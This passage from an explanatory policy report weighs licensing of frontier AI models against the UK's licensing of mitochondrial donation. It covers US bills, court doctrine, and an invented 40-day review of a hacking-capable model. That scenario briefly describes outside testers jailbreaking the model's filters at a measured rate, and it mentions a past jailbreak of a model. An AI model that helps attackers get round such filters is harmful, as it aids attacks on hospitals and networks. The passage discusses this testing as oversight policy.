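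Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training one. Many large open-weight models fit on one server with eight AI chips. Inspecting data centres could therefore help a regulator find a new frontier model before release, but not everyone who runs a copy afterwards. The regulator would also need to revise the training threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations.

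Controls on chips reach further abroad, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. The restrictions may have slowed Chinese developers, but they have still stayed within months of the leaders. A regulator that relied on chip controls alone would, at best, delay development. Developers can also rent chips in a third country, much as Zhang divided his work between New York and Guadalajara. A rule that covered only the place of training, or only the place of sale, would leave a similar gap.

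A single country has the most power over foreign models when it regulates hosting. The EU's AI Act already applies to models that a company places on the European market, wherever it trained them. A British law could similarly ban cloud companies and app stores from offering an unlicensed model above a capability threshold, and require them to check who rents large numbers of chips. Hospitals, banks and most members of the public would then use licensed models, because few would want to run their own. The law would not stop a criminal from running a downloaded copy on a private server.

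Regulators can also only penalise people they can identify and reach. The FDA could write to Zhang because he had a business in New York. A regulator has similar influence over a foreign developer with local customers, staff or assets, but almost none over a person who uploads a model anonymously.

An AI regulator can still test the models it does not license. The National Academies advised the FDA to use data from treatment abroad, and the Greek trial shows how useful such data can be. The regulator could examine each major open-weight model as soon as it appears and warn the operators of hospitals, power grids and other likely targets about what attackers can do with it.

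## Time, cost and the case for and against licensing AI

The HFEA granted Newcastle a licence six years after the health secretary requested a scientific review. In 2026 OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 by 13 days at the US government's request. Whether either wait was too long depends on whom it harmed and what the reviewers learned in the meantime.

### Fourteen years in stages

The table counts months from the request of February 2011.

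| Stage | Completed | Months taken | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scientific review | April 2011 | 2 | 2 months |
| Two more reviews, consultations and drafting, up to the Commons vote | February 2015 | 46 | 4 years |
| Regulations take effect | October 2015 | 8 | 4 years 8 months |
| Fourth review and the HFEA's decision | December 2016 | 14 | 5 years 10 months |
| Clinic's licence | March 2017 | 3 | 6 years 1 month |
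| First patient's approval | August 2017 | 5 | 6 years 6 months |
| First published results | July 2025 | 95 | 14 years 5 months |

Much of the first six years was spent waiting for experiments that needed donated eggs, and a deadline would not have increased the supply. The laboratory work continued while Parliament debated, so the legal steps probably delayed treatment by less than the table suggests. Once the evidence was ready, the HFEA took less than four months to accept the panel's report and license the clinic.

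### Who paid for the delay

A woman who was 36 when the process began was 42 when Newcastle got its licence, an age at which few women conceive with their own eggs. Some of the women waiting already had a sick child or had lost one. An earlier licence might have allowed them to have a healthy child, though it could not have cured a child who was already sick.

The wait probably affected few families. Newcastle's patients had eight children in the eight years after the licence, so at that pace a six-year wait meant about six fewer births. If the Department of Health's forecast of 10 to 20 families a year had been right, 60 to 120 families would have missed out.

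The delay reduced the risk of a mistake that would have harmed the children. The method Newcastle used in 2011 damaged more embryos than its later one, and nobody had yet reported reversion in stem cells from human embryos. A clinic licensed then would have had less reason to limit the treatment to women for whom embryo testing was unlikely to work, so more children might have fallen ill.

A regulator usually gets more blame for harm than for delay, because newspapers can interview the parents of a sick child but nobody can identify a child who was never conceived. Patient charities partly corrected this imbalance by campaigning for mitochondrial donation. In AI, the companies that gain from an early release have money and lobbyists, while the people criminals will use the model to attack don't yet know they will be victims.

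### What a month costs in AI

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra 56 days later. At that pace, it would release about 40 models in the time Britain took to license one clinic for mitochondrial donation. The decision on the first patient's application took 64 days, longer than the gap between the two releases.

American reviews were much shorter. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, and the June executive order allows officials up to 30 days with a model before its trusted partners get it. Thirty days is still more than half of the gap between OpenAI's two releases. During a review, however, customers can keep using the previous model, so they lose only the improvement. A review is worth the delay if:

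chance of serious harm × share of that harm the review prevents × size of the harm > daily benefit lost × days of delay

Suppose a new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and a review would prevent half of that damage. The review is then worth $50 million on average. If customers lose $1 million a day by waiting, a 30-day review costs $30 million and is worthwhile. If weak tests mean the review would prevent only a tenth of the damage, it is worth $10 million, less than the delay costs. But if the customers who most need the model get it early, and the daily loss falls to $200,000, the delay costs $6 million and even the weak review is worthwhile. This invented example shows why the quality of the tests and early access for some users matter as much as the length of the review.

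### The case against approval before release

In spring 2026, after Kevin Hassett compared AI models to drugs, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued against mandatory approval in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. He argues that a drug is a physical product that enters the body, while a model is closer to software or publishing. American law normally punishes fraud or defamation after publication and does not require publishers to get permission first.

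Castro also doubts that officials could keep up with developers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft, he writes, whereas developers build AI models in months. He argues that uncertainty about the result of a review would discourage companies from experimenting. Foreign developers would carry on, and anyone could download their open-weight models.

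His political argument looks stronger after the events of June. He warns that officials can use a permission requirement to reward friends and punish critics. His example is Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, which would have gone very differently if the government could have held up all of the company's new models. Developers would then put more effort into pleasing regulators and less into their products.

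Licensing rules can also protect dominant companies. Smith (2024) supports licensing in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* but warns that overbroad restrictions could lock in the dominance of a few firms. A review that costs $20 million would take 0.2 per cent of a $10 billion development budget but 2 per cent of a $1 billion one. The smaller company might also run out of money while it waits for a decision.

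The tests may not be good enough to justify these costs. In 2024, Smith called the science of AI evaluation "very much in its infancy". Two years later, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) found that experts still had no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. A licence based on poor tests could make customers less careful without making the model safer.

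Castro proposes giving CAISI more money to test models in partnership with companies, and fixing the insecure software that criminals already exploit without advanced AI. Both measures would help whether or not Congress created a licence, but they would not stop a developer from releasing its model after hearing about a serious danger.

### Whether American courts would allow it

An American licensing law would probably face a free speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", an official ban on speech before anyone has heard it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how such a challenge might go.

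Mark and Scher discuss *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which the creator of an encryption program objected to needing a licence under the arms export rules. A district court agreed that his software was a form of speech. The appeal judges did not extend free speech protection to object code, the version that a computer runs, and the case never reached the Supreme Court. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text that people use a model to write, but probably not the model's weights.

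Even if a court treated releasing a model as speech, they think a licensing system with proper procedures could survive. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing law because a censor could block a film without having to justify this promptly in court. An AI law with short deadlines and a quick hearing would therefore be easier to defend than one that let officials wait indefinitely.

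Mark and Scher see administrative law as the bigger obstacle. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect Congress to give an agency clear authority before the agency takes on a power of great economic or political importance, so a president could not safely create a general licensing system by executive order. The normal process for making and changing federal rules may also be too slow for AI. They consider due process a minor risk, as long as the law makes clear what a developer is entitled to and from when.

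Both men work for organisations concerned with the dangers of AI, and a developer's lawyers would read the same cases less favourably. But the two men's analysis supports critics on one important point, by suggesting that the informal methods of 2026 would be a weak legal basis for a permanent system.

### The case for approval

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included a licensing system for advanced AI, but Congress did not adopt it. Smith suggested that a government could license the data centre, the training of a model and its release. He pointed out that a licence for release alone would not stop a foreign government from stealing a model from a badly protected data centre during training.

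His basic argument is that some harms are too severe to leave to lawsuits. A court cannot undo an epidemic, and the damages might exceed everything the company responsible owns. Mark and Scher add that governments tend to act only after a disaster. The United States created the FAA after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

Competition is another reason for licensing. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies are weakening their voluntary commitments because each fears losing ground to the others. On this view, more goodwill or more published reports would not solve the problem, because a company that waits would still lose customers to one that does not. An authority that can block any company's release removes that disadvantage. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans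 for Responsible Innovation (ARI), similarly claims that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments, and that no outside standard prevented it. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but another company may not be as careful.

Supporters can answer the worry about political abuse by pointing to June, when officials influenced releases without published rules. ARI, Conner and *What Should Be Done*, an essay critical of the executive order, all call this de facto licensing. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would give officials less room to favour a friendly company than they have now.

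The burden on small firms is manageable if the duties depend on size and capability. The weakness of the tests is a harder objection to answer. The expert panel on mitochondrial donation dealt with uncertain evidence by recommending treatment for fewer patients, and an AI regulator could likewise allow a model for fewer users. That option supports reviewing models with a specific dangerous ability, but it is a poor reason to make every new chatbot wait for approval.

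### What Congress has in front of it

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, in June. It would make CAISI test every frontier model before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests were late. Khan points out that the rule would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. She also warns Congress not to cancel state laws before the federal tests exist, because there might then be a period with neither in effect. She notes that eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed tests modelled on the FAA's, after which the government could block or reverse a release.

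Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, on 4 June, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* praised the draft's mandatory outside audits. On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with five original cosponsors, including Trahan (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days in the draft to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

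The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would create an emergency power. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026), and the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that kill-switch proposals leave it unclear who decides, what stops working and when a shutdown is justified. In September, John Kennedy sought unanimous consent to advance a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, but the Senate blocked the attempt (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*,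 2026).

Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune have discussed a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would let the government block a release and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026), and Cruz said a committee could not take up the bill until after the November election. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee, published her own principles, which include federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety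 framework*, 2026).

The table compares the main proposals. A dash marks a part that is not among a proposal's main features.

| Proposal | Independent review | Published thresholds | Mandate from Congress | Staged access | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI tests models but cannot block them; yearly outside audits | CAISI would develop the measures later | OpenAI asks for one | – | – |
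| FRONTIER Act, which followed the Great American AI Act draft | Licensed private verifiers for the largest developers | Computing and spending levels in the bill; developers publish their own risk thresholds | Bill of July, not passed | – | Hearing, then federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | – | – | Bill of July, not passed | – | – |
| ARI's conditions | Government first, approved private bodies later | Binding federal standards | ARI asks for one | – | A "fair and clearly defined procedure" |
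| Senate draft | Senators disagree about who should test | No published text | Talks stalled in September | – | Federal court |

In August, ARI followed its conditions with a detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), under which the government would set binding standards for each developer's safety framework. In November, Craig Martin and Michael Kelly published an academic model on the website Just Security. Like ARI's plan, the model is not a bill. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

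The column omits staged access, although the June executive order provides for it and both Anthropic and OpenAI used it in 2026.

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Of these proposals, the FRONTIER Act is the most complete bill. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department. Expert panels could advise on the verifiers' licences, whereas the HFEA's panel assessed the treatment itself.

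The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of one incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The standard includes no method for weighing faster programming against a small chance of 50 deaths. It also doesn't require the verifier to consider whether a safer model could provide the same benefits, the kind of question the expert panel asked in 2016.

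The developer would not need permission to release a model, but the commerce secretary could restrict the model's development, internal use or release after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to a federal court in Washington.

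Such an order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. Anthropic says the June directive on Fable did not do either in any detail. Federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the act. They might still use export controls and give a different reason, so Congress would need to decide whether to prevent that as well.

Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Department could raise the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations but not lower it. This could weaken the act over time, because as training becomes more efficient, developers could eventually train a dangerous model using fewer operations than the threshold.

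### An illustration: 40 days for a hacking model

Suppose a developer has built a closed model that can find serious software flaws without human help. A statute gives a regulator 40 days to review it in three stages. The scheme and the figures are invented.

| Stage | Time limit | Who can use the model | If the regulator is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | 10 days | The developer's testers and the regulator | 20 vetted organisations get access |
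| Use by defenders | 20 days | 20 vetted organisations | Access widens to 200 vetted organisations, but not to the public |
| Decision on general release | 10 days | The same organisations | A judge has 10 days to grant more time; otherwise the filtered version goes on sale |

The developer submits one exact version of the model, a list of its tools and a safety case. The regulator has already published its threshold, which classes a model as high-risk if it breaks into at least one of 20 well-defended test systems without help, using a previously unknown flaw. A model that broke into none could go on sale after the first stage. This model breaks into six, so the review continues.

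On day 10, the regulator opens the model to 20 organisations that maintain widely used software or run hospitals and power grids. They find 300 serious flaws in their own systems and repair 240 by day 30. Meanwhile, outside testers attack the version meant for the public, which has filters to block hacking requests. They succeed in four of 10,000 attempts, or 0.04 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could be as high as 0.09 per cent, just below the 0.1 per cent limit the regulator set in advance.

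Someone who made 1,000 attempts at that measured rate would still have about a one-in-three chance of success. The licence therefore requires the developer to suspend an account after ten blocked attempts, by which point the chance of success is about 0.4 per cent. The developer must also check identities so that an attacker cannot get around the limit by opening 100 accounts.

On day 40 the regulator approves the filtered version for the public and limits the full version to vetted organisations. The developer must report serious incidents within 72 hours. The regulator can suspend public access if a new jailbreak gives attackers an ability that models already on sale do not provide. If Anthropic's own tests were right, the Fable jailbreak would not have led to a suspension under that rule.

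OpenAI's blueprint would have let the developer sell the model to everyone if the regulator had not decided by day 30. That rule rewards companies for overwhelming a small agency. Under the British system, a patient gets no treatment until the committee decides, so the regulator can refuse by doing nothing. Under the scheme described here, a late decision first extends access to people who defend computer networks, and the regulator then has to justify any further delay to a judge.

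The schedule is demanding but possible. A regulator with 100 reviewers could spend 3,200 hours on each model, which would occupy about 14 of them for the full 40 days. The repairs are the weaker part of the plan, because 60 flaws are still unrepaired on day 40 and many hospitals take months to install an update. If those flaws were in life-support equipment, the regulator would have good grounds to ask the judge for more time.
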